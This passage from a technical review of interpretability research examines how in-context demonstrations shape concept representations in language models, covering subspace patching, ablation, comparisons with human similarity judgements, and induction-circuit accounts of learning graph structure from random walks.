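Four of these models named about half or more of the objects without any demonstrations. Across all 15 models, accuracy averaged 25.2 points lower without demonstrations than with 24 correct pairs. Part of that gap probably comes from format, because a model that gives the right word inside a longer phrase fails an exact match.

The demonstrations raised MPT-7B's accuracy by 20 points but its category score by little more than one. They barely changed the broad arrangement of the model's concepts, although they may have changed the finer relations within a category. In LLaMA 7B, accuracy and the category score both rose steeply.

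The mismatched prompts have the same format and about the same length as the correct ones. If format and length alone produced the geometry, the categories should have been equally good, but in nine of the 15 models they were more than ten points worse. Pythia 6.9B, one of the exceptions, seems to have picked up mainly the format, since its categories were nearly as good with mismatched pairs and its accuracy was higher than with no demonstrations. The control isn't perfect, because mismatched pairs also demonstrate a task, answering with an unrelated word, and a capable model may prepare to do that at the final arrow. The drop in the nine models shows that the pairing matters, but not how much structure the correct pairs add to what the model would have had without them.

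### The misleading-label experiment

Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model works out what a description refers to or copies whatever followed that description in the demonstrations. They did this by putting a false answer to the query in the prompt.

They took a query description, say "Earth's natural satellite", and made it one of the demonstrations, but with a wrong label. The label was a random capital letter, a random string of lower-case letters about as long as an English word, or the name of another object that did not occur elsewhere in the prompt. The other $N - 1$ demonstrations were correct pairs for other objects. The prompt ended with the same description again as the query. With $N = 3$ it might have looked like this:

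```
dried grape ⇒ raisin
Earth's natural satellite ⇒ K
a small guitar having four strings ⇒ ukulele
Earth's natural satellite ⇒
```

Xu and colleagues then counted how often the model answered "K" and how often it answered "moon".

When the false pair was the only demonstration, LLaMA3-70B copied the false label. With more correct pairs for other objects, it copied the label less often and gave the right word more often. The same shift occurred with letters, strings and words. The word "moon" appears nowhere in such a prompt, so the model has to supply it from training. The pairs for the raisin and the ukulele lead it to do so, but it is unclear how.

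Copying is a sensible response to a single pair, since the only evidence is that this description goes with "K". Once the prompt contains several objects with their correct names, the evidence favours naming over copying, and the false pair looks like an exception. A pure lookup table would have kept answering "K", so the experiment rules out that explanation for the larger model.

Xu and colleagues further conclude that relationships among concepts are pivotal to the model's inferences. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the correct pairs only establish that the task is to name things, so any correct pairs would work, however unrelated their objects are to the moon. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the other objects were selected at random. A further experiment could compare demonstrations about planets and comets with the same number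 about fruit. If relationships among concepts matter, the planets and comets should overcome the false label sooner. The original experiment also recorded only the model's answers, so it doesn't show what happened to the representation of MOON as the correct pairs accumulated.

As a baseline, Xu and colleagues put the *correct* pair for the query into the prompt, so that the model only had to repeat "moon". Accuracy on these queries declined rather than levelling off as they added demonstrations, and it eventually fell below the accuracy the model reached when the prompt did not contain the answer.

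A shift from copying to inferring would explain part of the decline, because inference gets about one object in ten wrong and copying can avoid those errors. But such a shift could not bring accuracy below the ordinary level. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to subtle conflicts among the demonstrations, with the other concepts overshadowing the identical one. The decline may also occur because the other demonstrations all have different answers, and a long list of them may make the model less likely to repeat an answer from the demonstrations.

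LLaMA3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, also moved gradually from the false label to the right word. Unlike the 70B model, it never regained its ordinary accuracy, and it did particularly badly when the label was a letter or a meaningless string. Xu and colleagues describe the capacity to use cues from other concepts as emergent, meaning it appears only in sufficiently capable models. Results from two models are weak evidence for that claim, but they do show that the same demonstrations can influence some models more strongly than others, even when both models become more accurate as ordinary demonstrations are added.

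### Agreement with human judgements

The 120-demonstration reference comes from the model itself, so agreement with it can't show whether the relations among the concepts are any good. Human similarity judgements provide an outside standard.

One set of judgements comes from an odd-one-out task, in which people saw pictures of three objects from THINGS and chose the one that fitted least well with the others. For the same three objects, Xu and colleagues computed the similarity of each pair of concept representations and took the object outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. For example, if moon and star were the most similar pair among moon, star and raisin, the model's choice would be raisin. The researchers compared the model's choices with those of the majority, mainly on 1,000 triplets that several people had judged.

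Agreement rose with more demonstrations and levelled off at 52.41% after 48. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits the maximum to 67.67%, so the model's score is a little more than halfway between the two. FastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, reached 43.49%.

The model's choices differed from people's most often when the human choice depended on colour, followed by texture and shape. Xu and colleagues also tried to predict 66 dimensions of human similarity judgements directly from the concept representations, and the predictions were again worst for colour. People saw the colours in pictures, while the model had only a definition. The plateau at 48 may therefore reflect what a model trained on text has learned about how things look more than it reflects the number of demonstrations.

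A second standard is SimLex-999, a collection of human ratings for 999 pairs of words. The raters judged similarity rather than association, so cup and mug should score higher than cup and coffee. The rank correlation between the ratings and the model's similarities reached 0.776 with 72 demonstrations, the best figure Xu and colleagues give, compared with 0.464 for FastText. They report that the correlation improved as demonstrations increased, but it was already 0.771 with 48. The gain of 0.005 from 48 to 72 is smaller than the margin on either figure (0.009 at 48 and 0.007 at 72), so the correlation may well level off at 48 too. The choice of similarity function makes far more difference than those last 24 demonstrations. When the model's similarities are computed with cosine instead of rank correlation, the result for 48 demonstrations falls to 0.705.

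Agreement with people can keep improving after similarity to the 120-demonstration reference has levelled off, because the two measures depend on different parts of the similarity table. Most pairs that RSA ranks are of objects with little in common, such as a moon and a toaster, while many odd-one-out choices depend on much closer comparisons. Those closer comparisons could still be shifting at an RSA of 0.970 without much effect on the overall ranking. The levelling point for SimLex-999 also isn't strictly comparable with the levelling point of 24 for objects in THINGS, because SimLex-999 covers verbs and adjectives as well as nouns, and the demonstrations used with it come from WordNet, a large dictionary-like database of English.

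Xu and colleagues also tested how well the concept representations predict brain activity. Three people in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity, looked at pictures of 720 of the objects. The researchers fitted a linear model that predicted the activity at each point in the brain from the representations. Representations formed with 24 demonstrations explained modestly more of the activity than those formed with one, in much the same regions. The direction of this change agrees with the similarity judgements, although two settings are too few to show whether it levels off.

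### Differences between models

Most models became more accurate as the number of demonstrations increased from one to 24, but their accuracy plateaued at very different levels. A model's number of weights had a rank correlation of 0.915 with its accuracy at 24 demonstrations. Larger models also made better use of the context.

Xu and colleagues then compared the relational structures of different models, again at 24 demonstrations. Models that named more than 70% of the objects had similar structures. Models that named less than 50% differed from these models and from each other, so weak models don't share a structure that training later replaces. The closer a model's structure was to that of LLaMA3-70B, the better the model did on the definition task (a rank correlation of 0.870) and on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks of language understanding and reasoning (0.831). On individual benchmarks,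 the correlation ranged from 0.693 for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, to 0.856 for the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. The models answered the benchmark questions without demonstrations, so the relational structure measured in one kind of prompt predicts performance in a very different kind.

The evidence is weaker than the count of 67 models implies, because about half are snapshots of three models, MAP-Neo 7B, OLMo 7B and Pythia 6.9B, at different stages of training. Nearly everything about a model improves during training, so correlations across snapshots are expected and are weak evidence that one improvement depends on the other. One exception is Qwen2-0.5B, whose structure agreed poorly with that of LLaMA3-70B even though its developers trained it on 12 trillion tokens, far more than most of the others. Xu and colleagues suggest that its small size,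 about 0.6 billion weights, or the quality of its training data may be responsible.

The 2024 study partly tests whether good models are simply better at everything. Xu and colleagues found that most of the 15 models did about equally well on two grammar tests, although their accuracy on definitions varied widely. This shows that skill with definitions isn't the same as skill with grammar. It is weaker evidence against a general factor, because the grammar scores varied too little to reveal much of a correlation.

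### How far the structure is independent of context

Xu and colleagues conclude that the representations converge toward a "context-independent" structure. In the experiments behind this claim, the contexts differ only in how many pairs they contain and which ones. They all use the same arrow and style of definition, and draw their demonstrations from the same pool of about 370 objects. Separate random draws from this pool overlap considerably, and on average about eight of any 24 demonstrations would also appear in an independent draw of 120. The results therefore show that the structure hardly depends on which definitions come before the query, but they can't show what would happen with a different kind of prompt.

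Because the reference is the model's own final state, agreement with it would also rise if the model settled into a poor arrangement, or one specific to lists of definitions. Agreement with human judgements improved too, which answers much of this objection because those judgements come from outside the model. The cosine and parallelism scores do not help answer it, because they use the same reference.

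LLaMA3-70B's accuracy was 89.45% with the original definitions and 83.00% with new ones written by GPT-3.5, three for each object. This makes it less likely that the model had simply memorised the definitions in training, although GPT-3.5 was given the original wording when it wrote the new ones. On 21,402 concepts from WordNet, which included verbs, adjectives and adverbs as well as nouns, accuracy after 24 demonstrations was 71.59%. Words such as "have" and "make" are hard to define precisely, which may explain part of the drop. When Xu and colleagues shuffled all the words of each query description, accuracy was 77.52%, so for most objects the model can find the name without the word order.

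These extensions show that accuracy carries over to other wordings and concepts, but the claim about context concerns the geometry of the representations. The new definitions would allow a direct test of that claim. If the relations among the 1,854 objects stayed the same when every object had a different description, shared wording could no longer explain the similarity.

The 2024 study does vary the kind of prompt, and the geometry of some models changes a great deal. In one condition, Xu and colleagues replaced the definitions with the words themselves, so that each demonstration had the form "raisin ⇒ raisin" and the model only had to repeat the query. They took the representation at the final arrow, as before. LLaMA 2 13B and Mistral 7B still placed about 87% of the objects in the right category. LLaMA 2 7B placed only 44.0% correctly, compared with 89.0% after definitions, and LLaMA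 13B placed 38.0%, compared with 89.5%. The relations among the objects very likely changed in those two models, even allowing for the fact that cosine distance also changes when all the vectors shift together.

After the repetition prompts, the hidden states still contained most of the information about the objects, but the model had arranged the objects differently. Xu and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the same hidden states to predict features such as whether something lives under water. In LLaMA 13B, the classifiers' average F1 score (where 100 is perfect) was 79.0 with repeated words and 81.7 with definitions.

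Another experiment in the 2025 study supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues gave LLaMA3-70B two demonstrations that rated animals for size on a scale from 1 to 5, with whales at 5 and ants at 1, and then asked about other animals. They measured where each of the other animals' representations fell along the line from the ant's to the whale's. Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by danger or cities by wealth, these positions had a median rank correlation of 0.817 with human ratings. Xu and colleagues describe this as a flexible, context-dependent reorganisation of the representations. The structure is stable after a list of definitions but evidently adapts when the demonstrations set a different task, so "independent of the particular examples" describes the finding better than "context-independent".

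Xu and colleagues also note that models do not necessarily use these concept representations when they generate ordinary text. In 2026, Xu and colleagues removed and transplanted parts of the structure to test whether models use the representations even on the definition task.

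## Interventions that test whether the stable structure drives the answer

A similarity table reflects everything in the hidden states, including parts that no later layer responds to. Suppose a model copied the meaning of each description into a few directions of the hidden state at the final arrow, and all later weights ignored those directions. RSA would find a stable and sensible structure, yet the model would give the same answers without it. *Not all solutions are created equal* shows that a two-layer linear network with output $W_2W_1x$ can produce the same output from different hidden representations, because replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the product unchanged. One network in the paper solves its task perfectly with hidden representations arranged in the shape of an elephant.

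Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar gap in real language models. They used seven relations, such as antonym and cause–effect, and presented each in English, in a second language and as multiple-choice questions. They then ranked the attention heads by two measures. They used RSA to measure how well a head's outputs grouped the prompts by relation, whatever the format, and activation patching to measure how much a head's output helped the model answer when the demonstrations were scrambled. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 heads in the two rankings did not overlap, and the top 100 shared only six. To find out whether a model uses a structure, researchers therefore have to change it and see what happens to the answer.

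### A subspace shared by the later layers

Xu and colleagues did this for the definition task. For each layer of Llama-3.1 70B, they took the hidden states at the final arrow and found the directions that contain 95% of the variation among the queries. Up to about layers 36 to 40, these directions changed quickly from one layer to the next. After that they stayed largely the same, but it took many more of them to capture 95% of the variation. Xu and colleagues then used GCCA to extract the subspace that layers 38 to 79 share. It has about 1,180 dimensions out of 8,192, and they call it the conceptual subspace.

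With more demonstrations, the relations among the concepts (measured by RSA) and the directions of the subspace (measured by overlap) both become more alike across sets of demonstrations. This agreement rises until about 24 demonstrations and more slowly after that, so both aspects of the geometry level off at roughly the same point as accuracy.

Subspaces of 64 to 1,024 dimensions gave similar geometric results, but with 2,048 dimensions the agreement between layers and between contexts was much weaker. Xu and colleagues suggest that the additional directions depend more on the context. Part of the drop may also occur because the hidden states of 1,854 concepts can vary in at most 1,853 directions, so a 2,048-dimensional subspace must include directions in which the concepts do not differ.

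### Restoring the subspace in a corrupted prompt

To test what the subspace carries, Xu and colleagues corrupted the prompt in one of three ways. They replaced the descriptions in the demonstrations, the words in the demonstrations, or the query description with mismatched text of the same length. They then ran the model on the corrupted prompt and, at a single layer, copied in the subspace part of the hidden state from a clean run:

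$$h^{\text{patched}} = h^{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupted}})$$

Here $P$ projects onto the subspace, so everything outside it stays corrupted. The recovery is the share of the lost log-probability of the correct word that returns:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{corrupted}}}{\log p_{\text{clean}} - \log p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Because recovery is measured in log-probability, it can be high even when the probability remains well below its clean-run value. If the log-probability of "moon" is −0.2 in the clean run, −5.2 in the corrupted run and −0.7 after patching, the recovery is 90%, but the probability is 82% in the clean run, under 1% in the corrupted run and only 50% after patching.

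The table shows the best recovery with 24 demonstrations.

| Corrupted part | Peak recovery | Layer of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the demonstrations | 90.92% | about 40 |
| Words in the demonstrations | 87.81% | about 40 |
| Query description | 98.15% | about 42 |

When the demonstrations were corrupted, patching became gradually less effective in later layers, probably because the corrupted context had by then affected the rest of the hidden state. When the query was corrupted, recovery was still 82.24% at layer 78. In all three cases, recovery fell in the final layers, where the model is presumably converting the concept into a particular word.

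Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions recovered far less, so the size of the subspace does not explain the result. However, this control is weaker than it looks, because patching a random subspace of 1,180 dimensions transfers on average only 14% of the squared length of the difference between the clean and corrupted states. GCCA favours directions in which the concepts vary strongly, and patching those directions probably transfers much more. A stricter control would use another subspace that contains as much of the difference as the GCCA subspace does.

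It is also unclear how much of the recovery comes from the demonstrations. When only the demonstrations are corrupted, the clean and corrupted runs share the same query. The clean run's hidden state at layer 40 may already favour "moon", and patching it in would then copy the answer along with whatever the model had learned from the demonstrations. Patching from a clean prompt that asks about a raisin would separate these two effects. If the model then answered "moon" to the moon description, the patch must have restored the task rather than copied the answer.

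### Removing the subspace or keeping nothing else

Xu and colleagues also removed the part of the hidden state that lies in the subspace at one layer, leaving $(I-P)h$. The log-probability of the correct word fell by more than 1 around layers 44–45 and 77–78, so its probability fell to less than 37% of its former value. Removing a random subspace, even one with 2,048 dimensions, did much less harm. When they instead kept only $Ph$, the model performed almost as well as before at most layers and got worse only near the end of the network.

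The subspace is thus nearly sufficient at most depths. It is not fully necessary, partly because the deletion affects only one layer at the last position and leaves the hidden states over the demonstrations and the query description intact. Attention heads in later layers can collect information from those states again. They have little opportunity to do so after layer 77, which may be why deletion does so much damage there.

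The results were similar for four other tasks: antonyms, capitals, the countries of landmarks and the states of national parks.

### Carrying a difference from one context to another

A further experiment tests whether the relations among concepts matter, and whether they are the same in two contexts. Take two sets of demonstrations, A and B, with 24 pairs each. Xu and colleagues first used some of the concepts to learn a rotation $Q$ that lines up the subspace in A with the subspace in B. For two concepts left out of this fitting, say moon and star, they computed the difference in context A:

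$$\Delta = W_A^\top\,(h^{A}_{\text{moon}} - h^{A}_{\text{star}})$$

where $W_A$ contains the directions of the subspace in A. They rotated this difference and added it to the hidden state of the star in context B:

$$h^{B}_{\text{star}} \leftarrow h^{B}_{\text{star}} + W_B\,Q\,\Delta$$

If the concepts have the same arrangement in both contexts, and the later layers respond to it, the model should now answer "moon" to the description of a star. The score is the increase in $\log p(\text{moon}) - \log p(\text{star})$. It peaked at 17.13 near layer 44 and was still 10.36 at layer 78. If the logarithms are natural, an increase of 17.13 multiplies the odds of "moon" against "star" by about 27 million. The factor can be this large because the model normally gives "moon" almost no probability after a description of a star.

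The effect grew with the number of demonstrations and came close to the effect of using a difference taken from context B itself. Random subspaces did far worse. Rotations preserve distances and angles, so a rotation could not have worked on new concepts if the concepts had been arranged very differently in the two contexts. This is the best evidence that the structure RSA detects also affects the answer.

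The experiment doesn't show that the model compares the moon with other concepts when it answers. A difference that encoded only the words "moon" and "star" would also pass the test if the model encoded words in the same arrangement in both contexts. The peak at layer 44, with 36 layers remaining, makes it less likely that the difference encodes only words, but doesn't rule that out.

### Side effects of editing hidden states

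A patched hidden state is clean in one subspace and corrupted elsewhere, a combination ordinary prompts may never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common patching methods often create such unnatural states. This is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway the model never normally uses, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

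*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen. Suppose a state has two coordinates. Descriptions of the moon give $(2, 0)$ and descriptions of a star give $(-2, 0)$. Later layers ignore the first coordinate and would respond to the second, but the second is always zero. If a researcher copies the moon's value along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ into the star's state, the result is $(0, 2)$. The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the answer changes, although the model never used either coordinate to tell the two apart.

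Makelov and colleagues found such cases inside feed-forward blocks when they searched for directions that changed the answer. They argue that the hidden states passed between layers are less prone to the problem. An illusion is less likely in Xu and colleagues' experiment because they edited those hidden states, and because they used GCCA to choose the subspace for its agreement across layers, without regard to its effect on the answer.

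In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) searched unmodified models for interventions that produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, which Xu and colleagues also studied, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the directions that normally carry the information from their search. Their test often misses pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range, so low figures don't establish that wrong mechanisms are rare.

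### How the demonstrations build the subspace

Xu and colleagues identified the attention heads that matter for the answer by patching one head at a time from a clean run into a corrupted one. When the demonstrations were corrupted, the heads with significant effects were in layers 17 to 40, up to the depth where the subspace emerges. Many of these heads mattered for both descriptions and words, so they probably combine the two. When the query was corrupted, the important heads came later, mostly around layers 33 to 42 and at the very end.

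To see what these heads contribute, Xu and colleagues projected each head's output into the subspace and measured its size and its direction relative to the hidden states there. In layers 17 to 40, the important heads added more to the subspace than other heads did, and their output aligned more closely with the concept representations. Later heads added less but stayed well aligned. Some alignment is inevitable because the hidden state is the sum of what the components add, so the difference between important and unimportant heads is more informative. A more direct test of whether the important heads build the subspace would be to disable them and check whether it still forms.

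*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) describes a similar split between attention heads in classification tasks. Some heads move the hidden state towards a subspace defined by the possible labels, and others rotate it within that subspace towards the correct label. The paper's subspace comes from the model's output vocabulary, so it may differ from the one that GCCA finds.

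The heads' combined output also settles as demonstrations accumulate. In LLaMA-2-7B, *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) tracked the function vector, which is the summed output of the heads that carry task information. As the number of demonstrations rose from four to ten, the vectors for neighbouring demonstration counts became almost parallel. Some of this is expected because the tenth demonstration changes a smaller share of the prompt than the fifth does.

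Bakalova and colleagues' circuit study found that earlier demonstrations also shape the hidden states over later ones in Gemma-2 2B. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy at naming capitals with all routes open, with each example processed separately, and with connections from each example to the next.

| Demonstrations | All routes | Separate examples | Connected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
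| 1 | 80 | 23 | 46 |
| 3 | 90 | 40 | 79 |
| 5 | 85 | 36 | 66 |
| 7 | 88 | 33 | 74 |
| 10 | 88 | 41 | 80 |

Each figure is based on 100 queries, so small differences mean little. Without the connections, accuracy stays near 40% even as demonstrations are added beyond three. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 scored 78% on capitals with ten separate demonstrations, compared with 90% for the full model. On capitalising words, however, this larger model scored only 16% with separate demonstrations and 100% with all connections intact.

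The connections mainly carry information to later examples about what kind of thing the inputs and outputs are, such as countries and cities, and sometimes about what the task is.

An experiment with ambiguous examples shows how much this context can matter. The task was to give a verb's past tense, but seven of the ten demonstrations used verbs like "put", whose past tense is identical, so they could also have illustrated copying. The full model still got 95% right. When the examples were kept separate, it got 56%, and most of its errors were copies. A circuit with more connections reached 90%. Bakalova and colleagues then replaced what the final separator received from the three clear examples with values from a prompt in which all ten were clear. Accuracy fell to 46%, even though the replacements were also good examples of the past tense. The model had evidently represented the clear examples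 differently because ambiguous ones surrounded them. Making the same replacement for the ambiguous examples did not reduce accuracy.

Another result, from Gemma-2 2B, is relevant to the misleading-label experiment, in which correct pairs for other objects led LLaMA3-70B to stop using a false name for the moon. In Gemma, the final separator did not give more weight to demonstrations that resembled the query. When Bakalova and colleagues altered the vectors that determine these weights, using other examples of the same task, accuracy hardly changed. If LLaMA3-70B works the same way, pairs about fruit should overcome a false label for the moon as easily as pairs about planets. That would favour the simpler explanation, in which the correct pairs only establish the task. This is still a prediction, because the models and tasks differ.

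### Why removal hurts less with more demonstrations

Xu and colleagues found that removing the subspace did less damage as they added demonstrations, which fits poorly with the claim that demonstrations make the model depend more on the subspace. Over the same range, keeping only the subspace preserved the answer in deeper layers than before, and transfer between contexts became more effective. Xu and colleagues take the removal and isolation results together as a sign of more robust reliance on the subspace.

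The isolation result supports them in one sense, since the subspace becomes sufficient at more depths. But the subspace also becomes less necessary. Both can be true if the model has the same information inside and outside the subspace. Xu and colleagues mention this redundancy to explain why removing the subspace never destroys performance completely. More demonstrations could increase the redundancy by giving later heads more places to collect the information from.

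Other studies have found such backups. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer, another often compensates. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied eight attention heads in GPT-2 small that were known to act as backups for three others. Disabling heads one at a time barely distinguished the backups from the remaining heads (a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance). Measuring how much each head's importance grew after the three main heads were disabled raised the score to 0.94. A test that disables only one component can therefore miss a backup.

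However, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that when a model seems to compensate for a lost signal, a backup need not have switched on. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models and gradually reduced a signal that the answer depended on. Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights, meaning that they opposed the signal in the intact model and their opposition weakened in proportion to the signal. Removing such a signal also removes the opposition to it, so the net loss is small even if there is no backup.

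The method may also cause part of the change. Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting a component to zero removes an uncontrolled amount. Demonstrations can shift the average hidden state, as Matsutani and colleagues found in the grid task, so zeroing the subspace may alter the hidden state more after one demonstration than after 24. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reduces this problem by replacing the output of attention heads with their average output instead of zero.

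Measuring the effect in log-probability could produce the same pattern. Suppose "moon" has one rival, and removal always lowers the score of "moon" by 2 points relative to that rival. If the two words start level, the log-probability of "moon" falls by 1.43. If the demonstrations have already put "moon" 3 points ahead, it falls by only 0.26, although the difference in scores has changed by the same 2 points. Reporting that difference would remove this effect. If removal still had a smaller effect with 24 demonstrations, even after replacing the subspace part with its average, redundancy or counterweights would be the likelier explanations.

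The model's measured use of the structure increases with more demonstrations in transfer and isolation tests but decreases in removal tests, so for now there is no single curve that could level off.

### Smaller models and the limits of the method

Xu and colleagues repeated the interventions on five smaller models. In most of them, the conceptual subspace still did better than random ones, but by a smaller margin than in Llama-3.1 70B. In Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often did as well or better. Xu and colleagues conclude that smaller models rely on more diffuse representations and that a clean conceptual subspace emerges as models get larger.

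The random control, however, becomes less informative in smaller models, because the subspace takes up more of the hidden state.

| Model | Layers used | Hidden-state dimensions | Subspace dimensions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 38–79 | 8,192 | 1,180 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50–63 | 5,120 | 1,221 | 24% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16–31 | 4,096 | 1,245 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16–31 | 4,096 | 1,250 | 31% |
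| Qwen2.5 7B | 22–28 | 3,584 | 1,292 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32–36 | 2,048 | 1,537 | 75% |

Patching a random subspace in Qwen2.5 3B transfers about three quarters of the difference between two hidden states, so it should restore much of the answer regardless of where the model stores the information. The gap between the conceptual subspace and the random control would therefore shrink in smaller models even if all the models worked the same way. Size alone doesn't explain why random subspaces sometimes did better. In those cases, the conceptual subspace must have left out directions that the model needed. Testing subspaces that take up the same share of the hidden state in every model would be fairer.

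The method favours linear, high-variance structure that many layers share, so it may leave out such directions in the large model too. In Llama-3.1 70B, patching 2,048 dimensions restored more of the answer than patching 1,180, even though the larger subspace was less stable across contexts. The model therefore uses some information outside the part that demonstrations make stable.

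## Familiar words given new relations by the context

In the definition task, much of the stable structure could come from training, where the model had already learned that the moon is more like a star than a raisin. Park and colleagues ruled out this possibility by arranging unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random and prompting the model with random walks over the arrangement. Any trace of the arrangement in the hidden states must therefore come from the prompt. Their results started a dispute about whether the model uses this structure to answer or the structure is a side effect of copying.

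### Words on a grid

In the main experiment, Park and colleagues put 16 words in a four-by-four grid. Two words are neighbours if they are horizontally or vertically adjacent. The prompt lists the words that a random walk visits, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", and the model should continue with a neighbour of the last word. They also used a ring of ten words, for which the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk, and a hexagonal lattice of 30 words. Most of the results come from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

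They averaged each word's hidden states over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. After a short walk, the plot showed no grid, but as the walk got longer, the words moved into an arrangement like the grid's. In one of the rings, "apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the plot, as they were on the ring, and a longer context made the separation clearer.

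The plotted grid is stretched in the middle and cramped at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to how often each word appears. A long random walk visits each word in proportion to its number of neighbours, so the four central words appear twice as often as the four corner words.

The theory predicts that the first two components match the graph's lowest-energy drawing. The cosine similarity between the predicted and measured components was about 0.95 for the grid, 0.93 to 0.94 for the ring, and about 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice.

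The same structure appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma-2 models. Lepori and colleagues also found it in three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2 13B, although for some combinations of model and graph it formed early and then degraded as the walk continued. These replications leave little doubt that the geometry is real.

### Geometry first, accuracy later

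Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model assigns to valid neighbours of the last word. If the last word is "apple", its neighbours are "bird" and "house", and the model assigns them 0.5 and 0.3, the accuracy is 0.8.

In every model and task, Dirichlet energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly, so the geometry levelled off before accuracy did. Both were measured against the number of words in the prompt rather than the number of demonstrations. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the graph's structure correctly before it can make valid predictions, and that the reorganisation of its representations allows it to perform well.

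The order of events is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a single component of the model could contribute to the geometry early and to the answers later.

Accuracy rises slowly at first and then much faster when plotted against the logarithm of the walk's length. Park and colleagues fitted two straight lines to each curve and took the point where they meet as the transition. The transition came later in larger graphs and followed a power law, so each doubling of the grid's size multiplied the required context by the same factor.

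Park and colleagues suggest percolation as an explanation. When points are linked at random, a large connected cluster appears rather suddenly once there are enough links. As long as the known words form separate clusters, a model can reach an energy of zero by giving all the words in a cluster the same vector, which does not capture the arrangement inside the cluster. A map would therefore appear only once most of the words are connected. They call the analogy loose, mainly because their graphs are small. It also fits the ring better than the grid, because random pairs can leave the ring in pieces. The words visited by a single walk on the grid are always connected, so percolation could explain the grid result only if the model missed some of the steps.

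To rule out a trivial solution, Park and colleagues compared the model with a perfect memory. This imaginary solver gives a valid answer whenever the current word has already occurred, and fails otherwise. If each of $n$ words is equally likely at each of $l$ positions, its accuracy is

$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

With 16 words and 50 tokens, the baseline gives $1 - (15/16)^{50} = 0.96$. A stricter version, which requires the word to have appeared at least twice, gives 0.83. Llama-3.1-8B takes about 1,000 tokens to reach 0.90. Neither version matched the model's curve on a grid of 25 words or a ring of 50, so Park and colleagues concluded that memorisation can't explain the results.

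The comparison does show that the model isn't a perfect memory, but a model that copies imperfectly would also fall below the baseline.

### Days of the week

Some sets of words already have a strong order. Earlier research found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a new ring that linked non-consecutive days, and listed random pairs of neighbours from it.

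At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the usual order of the days of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The new ring's Dirichlet energy fell only in those last two components, so the context added a second arrangement without replacing the usual one.

The model's answers changed much more. At first it continued with days that are adjacent in the real week. That tendency weakened quickly, then more slowly, and with enough context the model followed the new ring instead, even though the old order still accounted for most of the variation among the hidden states. A measure such as RSA, which depends mainly on the largest sources of variation, could show very little change in such a case.

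### Copying as an explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the grid result in Llama-3.1-8B and offered a simpler account. Language models contain attention heads that continue repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that if B followed A earlier, the head predicts B when A appears again.

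Two kinds of attention heads carry out this rule together, forming an induction circuit. Suppose a walk contains "apple bird" and later returns to "apple".

1. At "bird", a previous-token head attends to the position just before and adds information about "apple" to the hidden state.
2. At the second "apple", an induction head looks for earlier positions that carry this information. It finds "bird".
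3. The induction head adds information about "bird" to the current hidden state, which raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, the two kinds of heads are enough to produce this behaviour in a small two-layer model, but the mechanism in larger models is more complex. On a random walk, the rule never produces an invalid step, because every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours. After several visits to "apple", the circuit can divide the probability among all the neighbours that have followed it so far, without a map of the graph.

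A copying circuit can also learn slowly. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that a marker at the beginning of the text, which many models receive, lets an induction circuit add a constant number of imaginary observations to its counts. This makes its predictions cautious when it has few real observations. Suppose the imaginary observations carry a total weight of 7, spread thinly over the whole vocabulary. On a 16-word graph, the current word has occurred about $l/16$ times, so valid neighbours receive a share of roughly

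$$\frac{l/16}{l/16 + 7}$$

| Tokens in the walk | Perfect memory | Cautious copier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

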